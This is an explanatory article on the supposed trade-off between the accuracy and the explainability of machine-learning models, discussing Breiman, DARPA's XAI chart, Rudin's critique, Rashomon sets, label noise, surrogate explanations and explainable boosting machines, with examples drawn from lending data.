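# The trade-off between model accuracy and explainability, and when explanations are not advisable

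## What is the accuracy–explainability trade-off, and where did the idea come from?

The accuracy–explainability trade-off is the idea that the machine-learning models that predict best are also the hardest to understand, so a user who wants more accuracy must accept less explainability, and vice versa. A machine-learning model is a prediction rule that a computer has fitted to past cases with known outcomes. Lenders have used such rules since the 1960s to decide who gets credit, and a bank's choice of model is a simple example of the supposed trade-off.

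Suppose a bank wants to use its records of several thousand old loans to predict which new applicants will default. One model is a points score that fits on a sheet of paper. It adds points for years in the same job and subtracts points for each recent late payment, and the bank declines applicants whose total is too low. A loan officer can calculate the score by hand and tell the applicant what raised or lowered it. The other model combines the votes of several hundred decision rules that a computer has built. It identifies more of the future defaulters, but nobody at the bank can follow how it reaches a particular answer. The bank must weigh the losses it would avoid with the second model against the drawback that its officers, customers and regulator cannot understand it.

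### The terms

*Accuracy* means how well a model predicts cases outside the data it learned from. The simplest measure is the share of predictions that are correct, but in lending this can make a useless model look good. If 5% of borrowers default, a rule that approves everybody is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often use the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a model predicts a quantity, such as the amount a bank will lose on a loan, the usual measure is the average size of the error.

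A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot follow. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Only complexity is relevant to the trade-off. If a bank published its secret points-based scoring system, the system would predict just as accurately as before, at least until applicants learned how to raise their scores.

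An *inherently interpretable model* is one that its designers have built so that people can follow how it reaches each output. Three families come up again and again:

- A *linear model* multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The third late payment then counts exactly as much as the first.
- A *decision tree* is a sequence of yes-or-no questions (Any late payment this year? Debt above half of income?) whose answers lead down a branch to a prediction. A short tree is easy to read, and one with hundreds of branches is not.
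- A *generalized additive model* (GAM) adds up one contribution per input, as a linear model does, but each contribution can follow a curve. Default risk might fall steeply with age among young borrowers and then level off, and the bank can plot that curve and inspect it.

The *accuracy gap* on a task is the accuracy of the best available model minus that of the best inherently interpretable one. If the bank's black box has an AUC of 0.80 and its best readable score has an AUC of 0.78, the gap is 0.02. Both models must be the best of their kind, because comparing a strong black box with a carelessly made points score overstates the gap.

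A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, leaving the model itself unchanged. It too comes in several forms:

- A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for an output. If an applicant's estimated risk lies eight percentage points above the average, the attribution might assign five of them to late payments and three to debt. SHAP and LIME are widely used methods of this kind.
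- A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the output. In Rudin's example, a lender tells a refused applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan.
- A *surrogate model* is a simple model that an analyst fits to imitate a black box and offers as its explanation. The analyst trains a short tree, say, to reproduce the black box's decisions, not to predict who in fact repays.

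*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. An explanation can satisfy the applicant and still give the wrong reason for the decision.

### Two claims under one name

People use the phrase "accuracy–explainability trade-off" for two claims. One is that choosing an inherently interpretable model reduces accuracy. The other is that adding explanations to a black box can preserve its accuracy but creates other problems. For instance, the explanations may be unfaithful to the model or reveal information that its owner, such as a bank, wanted to keep private.

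The bank needs to settle these separately. If the accuracy gap is close to zero, it can use the points score and doesn't need post-hoc explanations. If the gap is large but the explanations of the black box are faithful and useful, it can have most of the accuracy and explainability it wants. It faces a dilemma only if the gap is large and the explanations are poor.

Lipton writes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that post-hoc methods are attractive because they let people interpret opaque models "without sacrificing predictive performance". Performance stays the same because these methods do not change the model. This does not establish how useful the explanations are, and Rudin argues that they can never be wholly faithful to the model.

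### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped create the decision-tree algorithm CART and the random forest, did much to popularize the claim that interpretable models are less accurate. His paper *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger, which he put at 98% of the profession, assumed that the process generating the data had a particular form, often linear, and estimated its weights. The smaller treated that process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted.

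Breiman belonged to the smaller culture. One lesson he drew from its recent successes was that "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred trees, with some randomness in each, and combines their predictions by vote. He gave this method an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability.

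The grades were based on a comparison of the forest with a single tree on ten data sets. The size of the gain depended heavily on the task. The forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. Because the comparison used a tree from one algorithm rather than the best interpretable model anyone could build, it may overstate the accuracy gap.

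Breiman advised analysts to predict accurately first and then try to understand why. He illustrated this with records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Logistic regression, a linear model that doctors know well, misclassified 17.4% of held-out patients, while a random forest misclassified 12.3%. To learn which inputs mattered to the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the error rose. Two inputs mattered most, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%. The weights of the logistic regression had indicated a different pair. A regression using only that pair misclassified 22.9% of patients, more than the 20.6% misclassified by predicting that everybody survives.

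The readable model had given the worse account of the disease. But Breiman wanted to know what drives an outcome in the world, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan wants to know what drove the bank's model. The weights of a logistic regression show that exactly, even when they are a poor guide to who repays.

Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company now known as FICO, thought the dilemma had a solution. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, he wrote that in his experience the company's scorecards were both accurate and readable. He described them as GAMs with steps in place of smooth curves. They had to be readable because clients insisted on it and the company sometimes had to wait for lawyers and regulators to approve a score. On one data set, he built what he called the Fat Scorecard, which used 27 characteristics of the borrower and 162 weights, and it slightly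 outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

Hoadley gave no error rates and said that he could not claim the same for every data set. The Fat Scorecard also beat a thinner, more traditional scorecard on all four test samples, including samples from one, two and three years later, so making a scorecard larger did improve its accuracy somewhat.

Breiman replied that readable models usually predict less well and that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. He recalled a money management company that picked stocks with large neural networks. Its analyst fitted binary trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the trees to clients, which kept the clients happy. Breiman argued that an analyst can explain a black box afterwards in this way, and wrote that in both stock prediction and credit rating, interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed".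 The trees were surrogate models, but Breiman did not say how closely they matched the networks.

### The DARPA chart

The best-known picture of this idea dates from August 2016, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited bids for a research programme on explainable AI. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, but cited no study to support this. It said that the methods that performed best, such as deep learning (neural networks with many layers), were often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate.

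The next day, the programme's manager presented a chart to prospective bidders. The chart, from the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), plotted families of methods by prediction accuracy and explainability.

Gunning's chart was not based on data, so it is not evidence of the size or shape of the trade-off. Gunning labelled the explainability axis "notional" on the slide. Gunning and Aha again called the chart a notional graph in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, and softened the text to say that there "seems to be" a tension. Turek kept the word "notional" in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later set of DARPA slides. Rudin pointed out that neither axis has units, yet the chart looks like the result of an experiment in which somebody ran all the methods on the same data. Giving each method a single position also implies that the ranking is the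 same on every task, but in Breiman's comparison the forest's lead over the tree was about one percentage point for diabetes and eleven for handwritten digits.

Gunning used the trade-off as a backdrop for three research strategies meant to raise explainability while keeping performance high. Bidders could modify deep networks to learn features people can recognise, develop better interpretable models, or treat any model as a black box and infer an explainable approximation from it, which is the surrogate approach. DARPA was therefore funding both post-hoc explanations and work to narrow the accuracy gap. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective on the finished work, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported some evidence that explainability can improve performance, because training a system to produce explanations gives it more to learn from, though they added that this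 may not hold in all cases.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published the best-known attack on the trade-off in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. The paper reproduces the DARPA chart as an example of blind belief in a myth. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, which is a more careful claim than the one the paper is known for. She reports that complex and simple models often show no significant difference in performance when the data form a table of meaningful inputs, such as income and payment history. She also questions whether it is fair to conclude that interpretable models are less accurate by comparing CART, an algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018.

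Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But interpretable models helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved accuracy significantly. The team could have used interpretable models to clean the data and then deployed a black box, but it would have gained little if the algorithms still differed by at most 1%.

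Rudin does not deny that simplicity has a price during training. One approach she recommends is to search for the model *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* misclassifies) + λ × (size of *f*),

where size is, for example, the number of rules in a list or of end points in a tree. The number λ is the training error that the analyst will accept in order to make the model one rule shorter. At λ = 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin's contention is that on new cases, for most tables of data, the price comes out close to zero if the analyst does the work. She grants that the work can be considerable, because such searches are computationally hard and the choice of sensible constraints takes knowledge of the field.

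Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes part of the disagreement to different meanings of "simple". On her reading, Breiman meant linear models and CART trees, and CART chooses its questions by rules of thumb without optimising the tree as a whole. Rudin counts as simple any model small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, including GAMs and fully optimised trees, which computers can now find within seconds or minutes. She holds that Hoadley's experience was the norm because, in theory, when many different models predict about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

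But Rudin limits this claim to problems in which the outcome stays uncertain even when all the inputs are known, such as predicting loan repayment. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in images and language, where the right label is seldom in doubt. Much of Breiman's evidence is therefore compatible with hers. On the same tabular dataset, a random forest may beat a CART tree by a wide margin while a good GAM matches the forest.

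### Interpretable in which sense?

"Interpretable" is no clearer than "simple". Lipton separates post-hoc interpretation from three forms of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

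The bank's short points score does well on all of these. Hoadley's Fat Scorecard is decomposable, since each of its 162 weights applies to a stated fact about the borrower, but it is hardly simulatable, since no loan officer could hold it all in mind. A large deep network is neither simulatable nor algorithmically transparent. Its inputs may still be easier to understand than those of a competing linear model, because deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data.

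Whether there is a trade-off can depend on which of these the user wants. Lipton cites work in which linear models approached the performance of recurrent neural networks, which process sequences such as a patient's readings over time, but only by using heavily engineered inputs that sacrificed decomposability. The trade-off would have been clear to a user who wanted inputs with a plain meaning, but small for one who wanted a training procedure with a provable result.

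A model's transparency also depends on its size. Lipton observes that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. A chart that gives each model family one fixed position would therefore mislead even if someone had measured both accuracy and explainability. Even a weight that anyone can read is not always safe to interpret. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include signs of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

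Researchers seldom check whether people can understand the models and explanations they describe as interpretable. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported on a review of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 126 (0.7%) had validated their methods with people. A study that compares accuracy with explainability has therefore probably measured only accuracy.

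## When should an interpretable model be expected to lose accuracy?

Requiring a model to be interpretable restricts the choice of models, and the best model in a restricted set cannot be more accurate than the best in the full set. Suppose a bank considers every decision tree with up to 500 end points, but its officers can read only those with ten or fewer. The full set includes every readable tree, so the best tree overall predicts at least as well as the best readable one. This holds however the bank decides which trees are readable.

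Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, built what they presented as the first formal study of the trade-off on this observation. They did not try to define interpretability. They assumed only that somebody can judge, for each model in a set H, whether it is interpretable, and they wrote H_I for the models that pass. If R(h) is the probability that model h misclassifies a new case, then

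lowest R(h) in H ≤ lowest R(h) in H_I.

The inequality applies to the best model in each set, but the bank does not know which model that is. It has to choose using several thousand old loans, and the more models it considers, the more likely a poor one is to look good on those loans by chance.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split the error of the model that the bank ends up with into two parts:

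error of the chosen model = approximation error + estimation error.

*Approximation error* is the error of the best model in the set. *Estimation error* is the extra error that results when the bank chooses a different model from the set. For example, a tree with 500 end points may have an end point that only three past borrowers reached. If two of them happened to default, the tree will predict default for every similar applicant, even if most such people repay.

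An interpretability requirement can only raise approximation error, but it often lowers estimation error. Suppose a bank's best possible large tree would misclassify 20% of new applicants and its best possible short tree 21%. If estimation error from limited data adds four percentage points for large trees and one point for short trees, the bank's large tree will misclassify 24% and its short tree 22%. Estimation error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many loans would reduce it to 0.4 points for the large tree and 0.1 points for the short tree. The large tree would then misclassify 20.4% of applicants and the short tree 21.1%.

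The general result uses the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a set of models is. It is the largest number of cases for which the set contains a model to match every possible assignment of labels. If the bank picks the model with the fewest errors on *m* past cases, its estimation error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√((VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / m).

When *m* is far larger than the VC dimension of the full set H, estimation error is small with or without the interpretability requirement, so any loss of accuracy comes from approximation error. When data are scarcer, the requirement may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible, so studies that found a trade-off need not contradict studies that found none.

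The benefit of the smaller set can disappear if the larger set contains an almost perfect model. The larger set's estimation error can then shrink in proportion to C/m rather than √(C/m), where C is the set's flexibility and m is the number of cases. For example, suppose there are 10,000 cases, C is 100 for the large set and 25 for the interpretable set, and only the large set contains an almost perfect model. Ignoring constants, the bound on estimation error is 100/10,000 = 0.01 for the large set and √(25/10,000) = 0.05 for the interpretable set, so the interpretable set has the worse guarantee even though it is less flexible.

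This analysis may also be too favorable to interpretable models, because it compares a restricted search with one that picks the model with the fewest training errors. People who build black boxes usually control complexity too, for instance by averaging many trees or stopping the training early, so they can avoid much of the estimation error without making the model readable.

The theory has another gap, which Dziugaite and colleagues list as an open problem. Their results require people to decide what counts as interpretable independently of the training data, but in practice people often look at the trained model and then decide whether they understand it.

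### Many equally good models

The bank cannot tell from the decomposition how much approximation error to expect. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. A large and varied set seems more likely to contain one.

Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. The *Rashomon set* is the formal version. For a class of models F and a margin θ that the analyst chooses,

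R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ},

where L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, such as the share of cases it misclassifies, and "best" is the model with the lowest loss. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in F that belong to the set. The *true* Rashomon set has the same definition but uses the loss on the whole population, which nobody can observe.

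Models that perform about equally well can differ in how much they rely on each input. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained several kinds of such models on credit data that FICO released for a competition in 2018, then scrambled one input at a time. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the loss by 3% for the trees and 23% for the regression.

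Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, set out to prove that a large Rashomon set tends to contain simpler models. Their easiest version assumes that the simple models are a random draw from the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good and 526 are drawn, the chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99^526, or half a percent. A similar guarantee takes 104 simple models if 5% of the complex models are good, and 5,156 if only 0.1% are.

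Simple models are not a random draw, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. Their main theorem replaces the lottery with geometry:

1. Measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ.
2. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it.
3. Fill the Rashomon set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit. A ball contains every model within δ of the one at its centre.
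4. Each ball must contain a simple model, by the assumption in step 2. Because the balls do not overlap, these simple models are all different.

The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls. The proof also requires a smooth loss, meaning that models with similar predictions have similar losses.

The conclusion depends largely on the assumption in step 2. If even one excellent complex model has a simple model close to it, then a good simple model exists, however small the Rashomon set. A larger set gives the analyst more simple models to choose from and allows a larger δ, so the simple models can be more thinly spread. But its size alone does not prove that a class of simple models, such as short trees, comes close to the good models. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify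 for the methods and data sets analysts use.

Instead, they suggest comparing standard algorithms, most of which performed about equally well in their experiments when the Rashomon set was large. An analyst can run half a dozen of these with little effort. If boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression all reach the same accuracy without overfitting, a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

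### From label noise to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes large Rashomon sets partly to *label noise*, the randomness in the outcome that remains when all the inputs are known. For example, two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay because one later loses a job.

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. Count 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. A model that is wrong on 10% of cases has a loss with variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then reverses 30% of the labels, the model is wrong on 34% of cases and the variance rises to 0.22.
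2. Training error becomes a poorer guide to error on new cases. For *n* training cases and a true Rashomon set of N models whose greatest variance is σ², the true error exceeds the training error, with probability 1 − δ, by at most (2/3n) log(N/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(N/δ)). With 1,000 cases, 10,000 models and δ = 0.05, an increase in variance from 0.09 to 0.22 raises this bound from about 5.5 to about 8 percentage points.
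3. The analyst notices the problem by testing models on held-out data, and turns to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four data sets, the depth of CART tree that performed best in such tests fell.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. As trees grow deeper, the number of bad trees increases faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for trees under certain assumptions, and found the same pattern when they calculated the ratios for trees and linear models on 19 data sets.

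By the earlier argument about balls, the higher Rashomon ratio then suggests that even simpler models may do as well.

The third step is the most convincing because it describes ordinary good practice. Analysts use simpler models when data are noisy, since complex ones tend to overfit. But the simpler model may still be a black box. As noise increased, the best number of trees in a boosted ensemble also fell, but an ensemble of fifty trees is not much easier to follow than one of two hundred. The fourth step is weaker than it sounds, since a ratio can rise merely because the class has shrunk, and the smaller class may contain fewer good models in total.

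A separate experiment avoids this objection by keeping the model class fixed. Semenova and colleagues took 12 data sets, reversed up to 25% of the labels at random, and counted the sparse trees of depth 4 in each Rashomon set. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. They say the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from such experiments, not from tight theoretical bounds.

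### A worked example

A more direct argument, which does not depend on how much data the bank has, shows how noise affects the accuracy gap. Suppose each applicant's record points to one outcome, but the opposite happens with probability η (below one half). The best possible classifier always predicts the outcome the record points to, so it is wrong with probability η. A simple rule makes the same prediction for most applicants but the opposite one for a share *d* of them.

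Where the two agree, they are equally accurate. As *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) notes in a similar setting, the extra error depends only on the cases where they disagree. In those cases the best classifier is wrong with probability η and the simple rule with probability 1 − η. The difference is 1 − 2η, so over all applicants the simple rule loses

d × (1 − 2η).

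If the rule disagrees with the best classifier on one applicant in ten, d = 0.10 and the results are as follows.

| Label noise η | Accuracy of best classifier | Accuracy of simple rule | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| 0.45 | 55% | 54% | 1 |

The rule is the same in every row. With no noise, the simple rule is wrong whenever it disagrees with the best classifier. At η = 0.45, it is right in 45% of the disagreements, so the best classifier gains little from them. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that real data sets have between 8% and 38.5% label noise. A rule with d = 0.10 would lose 8.4 points of accuracy at 8% noise and 2.3 points at 38.5%.

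The formula also explains why the Rashomon set grows. At η = 0.25, every difference in accuracy shrinks by half. A tree that was two points worse than the best model on clean labels is now one point worse, so a Rashomon set with a one-point margin includes it.

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, found the same factor in the penalised search that Rudin recommends, in which each extra rule costs λ. They proved that training on labels with noise η has the same effect, on average over the random reversals, as training on clean labels with a penalty of

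λ / (1 − 2η).

Noise multiplies the benefit of each extra rule by 1 − 2η but leaves the penalty λ for adding it unchanged. At λ = 0.01 and η = 0.30, the effective penalty is 0.025, so a rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 2.5% of the clean cases. Boner and colleagues tested this with sparse decision trees on data about loan defaults and reoffending. As they added noise, the best trees had fewer end points, in line with the formula, while accuracy on clean test data changed very little. They also reported that trees with only four to ten end points were as accurate as black-box models on eight such data sets.

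However, a poor model can also show a small loss when noise is high. *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models* (2021) points out that when labels are close to random, even a classifier that guesses is close to the best possible. At η = 0.45, a coin toss is right 50% of the time, which is only five points below the best classifier and four below the simple rule. At η = 0, those gaps are 50 and 40 points. The simple rule therefore gives up a fifth of the achievable improvement over a coin toss at every level of noise. If the bank earns its profit on that improvement, the one-point loss in the last row may matter a good deal.

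The example also assumes equal noise for all applicants. If the noise varies, the loss depends on the noise in the cases where the two models disagree. The general formula, restated in *A Multiclass Classification Approach to Label Ranking* (2020), averages the factor 1 − 2η over those cases. A lending data set might have 30% noise overall, while the simple rule goes wrong on a group of applicants with only 5% noise. With d = 0.10, the loss would be 9 points instead of 4. If the disagreements were all borderline cases, with noise near 50%, the loss would be close to zero.

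### Does the argument reach readable models?

Rudin concludes from this work that, given enough noise and simple models that can approximate complex ones well, a large Rashomon effect and an accuracy–simplicity trade-off do not occur together. Rudin and colleagues add that policymakers can tell before seeing any data whether simple, accurate models will exist, just by knowing that the outcomes are noisy. The worked example is a reason for more caution, because noise determines the factor 1 − 2η, but the share of disagreements *d* depends on the task and on the class of simple models. At η = 0.30, a rule that disagrees with the best classifier on 30% of cases loses 12 percentage points of accuracy.

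The definition of the Rashomon set also allows for some loss of accuracy. A simple model in a set with θ = 0.01 may be a full percentage point less accurate on the training data than the best model. Whether this counts as "no trade-off" depends on how much that difference matters to the user.

A more basic difficulty is that a "simpler" model in the theorems need not be readable. In the counting argument of Semenova, Rudin and Parr, "simpler" means only that the model comes from a smaller set, so a model from a list of 500 large neural networks would qualify. In one of their examples the simpler models are also readable, because the complex class contains all linear models and the simple class contains points-based scores with a few whole-number weights.

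The assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones raises the same problem. Rudin and colleagues defend it by noting that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree, but that tree may be far too deep to read. Semenova and colleagues list another result, on approximating a smooth function of *p* inputs by dividing the input space into N regions and making one prediction in each. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/p). Halving it takes twice as many regions with one input, but 1,024 times as many with ten. A good approximation therefore exists in principle, but it may not fit on a page. The error on real data may be smaller than this worst-case guarantee, and GAMs avoid the problem altogether when the inputs have separate effects that add up.

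### A good model may be hard to find

Even if an accurate readable model exists, an algorithm may not find it. Finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard for rule lists, decision trees and linear models with whole-number weights, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Sometimes there is no fast way even to get close to the best model.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the interpretability requirement itself makes learning difficult. Rules such as "refuse if (late payment and high debt) or (new job and no savings) or (previous default)" join three groups of conditions with "or", and the conditions within each group with "and". They are fairly easy to read, but unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm that must give its answer in this form can reliably learn them in a time that grows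 moderately with the number of inputs.

The problem becomes tractable if the algorithm can write its answer in a different form. Every such rule is equivalent to a long list of three-way alternatives, all of which must hold, such as "(late payment or new job or previous default) and (late payment or no savings or previous default) and ...". An algorithm can learn this list quickly by treating each possible three-way alternative as a new input. Twenty original yes-or-no inputs give up to 64,000 new ones. The learned list can be accurate, but few people could read it. Here the set of possible decisions contains a perfect readable rule, so approximation error is zero, but the bank may still end up with an unreadable model because it cannot find the readable one.

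A search for an accurate small tree can succeed even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Rudin and colleagues report that the optimising algorithm GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven end points on the FICO credit data that was about as accurate as the best black boxes. The older CART algorithm rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even when analysts rerun it many times on different samples of the data. For noisy tables, Rudin and colleagues advise analysts to establish a baseline with black boxes and then try to match it with modern interpretable methods. This comparison also protects the bank from relying on the theory when its conditions fail.

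### Tasks with little noise

When the outcome is almost certain given the inputs, 1 − 2η is close to one and nearly every disagreement with the best classifier is an error. The argument that noise favors simple models then no longer applies, as Rudin accepts for images and language. Even so, an interpretable model loses much accuracy only if the correct boundary is too intricate for it. The labels in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, have little noise, yet almost any method does well. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the large distance between the classes, which allows many different boundaries to separate the digits.

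There can also be many good models when noise is low. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that large neural networks can perform equally well while differing in their internal mechanisms, but all of these networks may be uninterpretable. The paper's approach is to constrain networks during training to produce an interpretable one, so any accuracy lost to the constraint has to be measured rather than inferred from the number of good models.

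The amount of noise also depends on the inputs. If the bank knows only an applicant's age and income, much of what determines repayment looks random. If it obtains every transaction from the past five years, some of that randomness becomes predictable, and a complex model may gain an advantage. Boner and colleagues think it is realistic to assume that the best current methods are already near the limit for predicting reoffending from the same types of data, but their argument does not apply to a bank or court that acquires different data.

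### Why imitating a black box is harder

Suppose the bank keeps its black box and fits a short tree to it as a surrogate model. The black box always returns the same answer for a given application, so the tree learns from labels that contain no noise. Rudin and colleagues conclude that imitating an existing model will generally involve a trade-off between simplicity and fit, even where learning from noisy outcomes does not.

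In the worked example, let the black box be the best classifier, let η = 0.45, and let a simple rule disagree with the black box on 10% of applicants. If the bank replaces the black box with the rule, it loses one percentage point of accuracy. If it keeps the black box and offers the rule as an explanation, the rule misstates the black box's decision for one applicant in ten. The rule does worse as an explanation because it must reproduce one particular model, whereas a bank learning from repayments can choose any good model, including a readable one.

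Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a fixed classifier when the tree is built from a given collection of simple questions. They proved that, if the collection is not too flexible, exactly one of three cases holds. Either trees cannot imitate the classifier to every desired accuracy, or they can but no limit on their depth holds for all data, or trees of some fixed maximum depth are enough for any data and any desired accuracy.

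Suppose the black box approves every applicant inside a circle on a plot of income against debt. A decision tree that splits only on income cannot copy it, because two applicants with the same income may fall on different sides of the boundary. A tree that can split along any straight line can approximate the circle with many short edges, but it is likely to need more edges the more closely applicants cluster around the boundary. If a ring just outside the circle contains no applicants, a polygon can be drawn with all its edges in that ring, and a tree with one split per edge copies every decision exactly.

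Imitation therefore usually involves a trade-off, but not always. Even in the favourable case, the tree's fixed depth may be too great for anyone to follow, and a question about a slanted line is harder to explain than one about income or debt alone because it combines the two. Bressan and colleagues prove only that the tree exists, and leave open how much data and computing time it would take to find it.

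## How large is the accuracy gap on tables of data?

The theory does not determine the size of the gap, so it has to be measured. Researchers have compared readable models with black boxes on several hundred tables of data, and their results depend heavily on which readable model they use. The traditional choices are short trees and linear models. In many recent comparisons, a stronger choice is a GAM with curves learned by boosting.

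### Curves and pairs

A GAM with inputs x₁ to x_m has the form

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + f_m(x_m).

Here β₀ is a baseline and each *shape function* f gives the contribution of one input. When the model predicts a quantity, such as the amount lost on a loan, g leaves the prediction unchanged. When it predicts a probability p, g is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so any sum of contributions corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

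Suppose a bank's GAM has a baseline of −3.0, which corresponds to a 4.7% risk of default. An applicant's late payments add 1.2, a short time in the current job adds 0.3 and low debt subtracts 0.1. The total is −1.6, or a risk of 16.8%. A loan officer can read every number in the calculation off a plot.

A linear model is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. In any GAM, the contribution of debt is the same whatever the applicant's income. If debt is dangerous only for people on low incomes, no choice of curves will capture that fully. A GA2M therefore adds effects of pairs of inputs:

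g(prediction) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The second sum runs over pairs of inputs. Each pair effect is a surface that an analyst can draw as a contour map. With m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 inputs, so these models often keep only the pairs that help most.

### How an EBM learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used GAM or GA2M. It learns by boosting, a technique in which each new small decision tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier trees have left. Training goes as follows:

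1. The algorithm starts with flat curves, so every case gets the same prediction.
2. It calculates the errors and fits a small tree to them, using only the first input. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve.
3. It recalculates the errors and does the same with the second input, then the third, and so on. After the last input it returns to the first, and it may go round thousands of times.
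4. It adds up all the trees for each input. Since the trees in f₁ ask only about x₁, they collapse into a single curve made of steps, however many there are.
5. For a GA2M, it then holds the curves fixed, ranks the pairs by how much they could reduce the remaining errors, and boosts trees that use one chosen pair at a time.

If late payments and an external credit score carry much the same information, the small steps in stage 2 keep the algorithm from attributing all of their shared effect to whichever one it processes first.

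XGBoost, a popular black-box method, also uses boosted trees, but each tree can use any combination of inputs, so nobody can sort the trees by input and plot the result. Restricting each EBM tree to one or two inputs keeps the model readable but reduces its accuracy when three or more inputs act together.

### What the extra flexibility buys

Data from a bike-rental scheme, with 17,379 records and 13 inputs, clearly show the value of each step. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, trained several models to predict the number of rentals and tested them on held-out records. The error is the root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

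| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 141.9 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 |
| Five-layer neural network | 56.1 |
| XGBoost | 40.6 |

Replacing the linear model's straight lines with curves cuts its error by 30%, and adding terms for pairs of features halves the remaining error. Koike attributes the second gain to strong interactions in the data. For example, the hour of the day probably has a different effect on working days, when people commute, than at weekends, but a GAM has to use one hourly curve for both.

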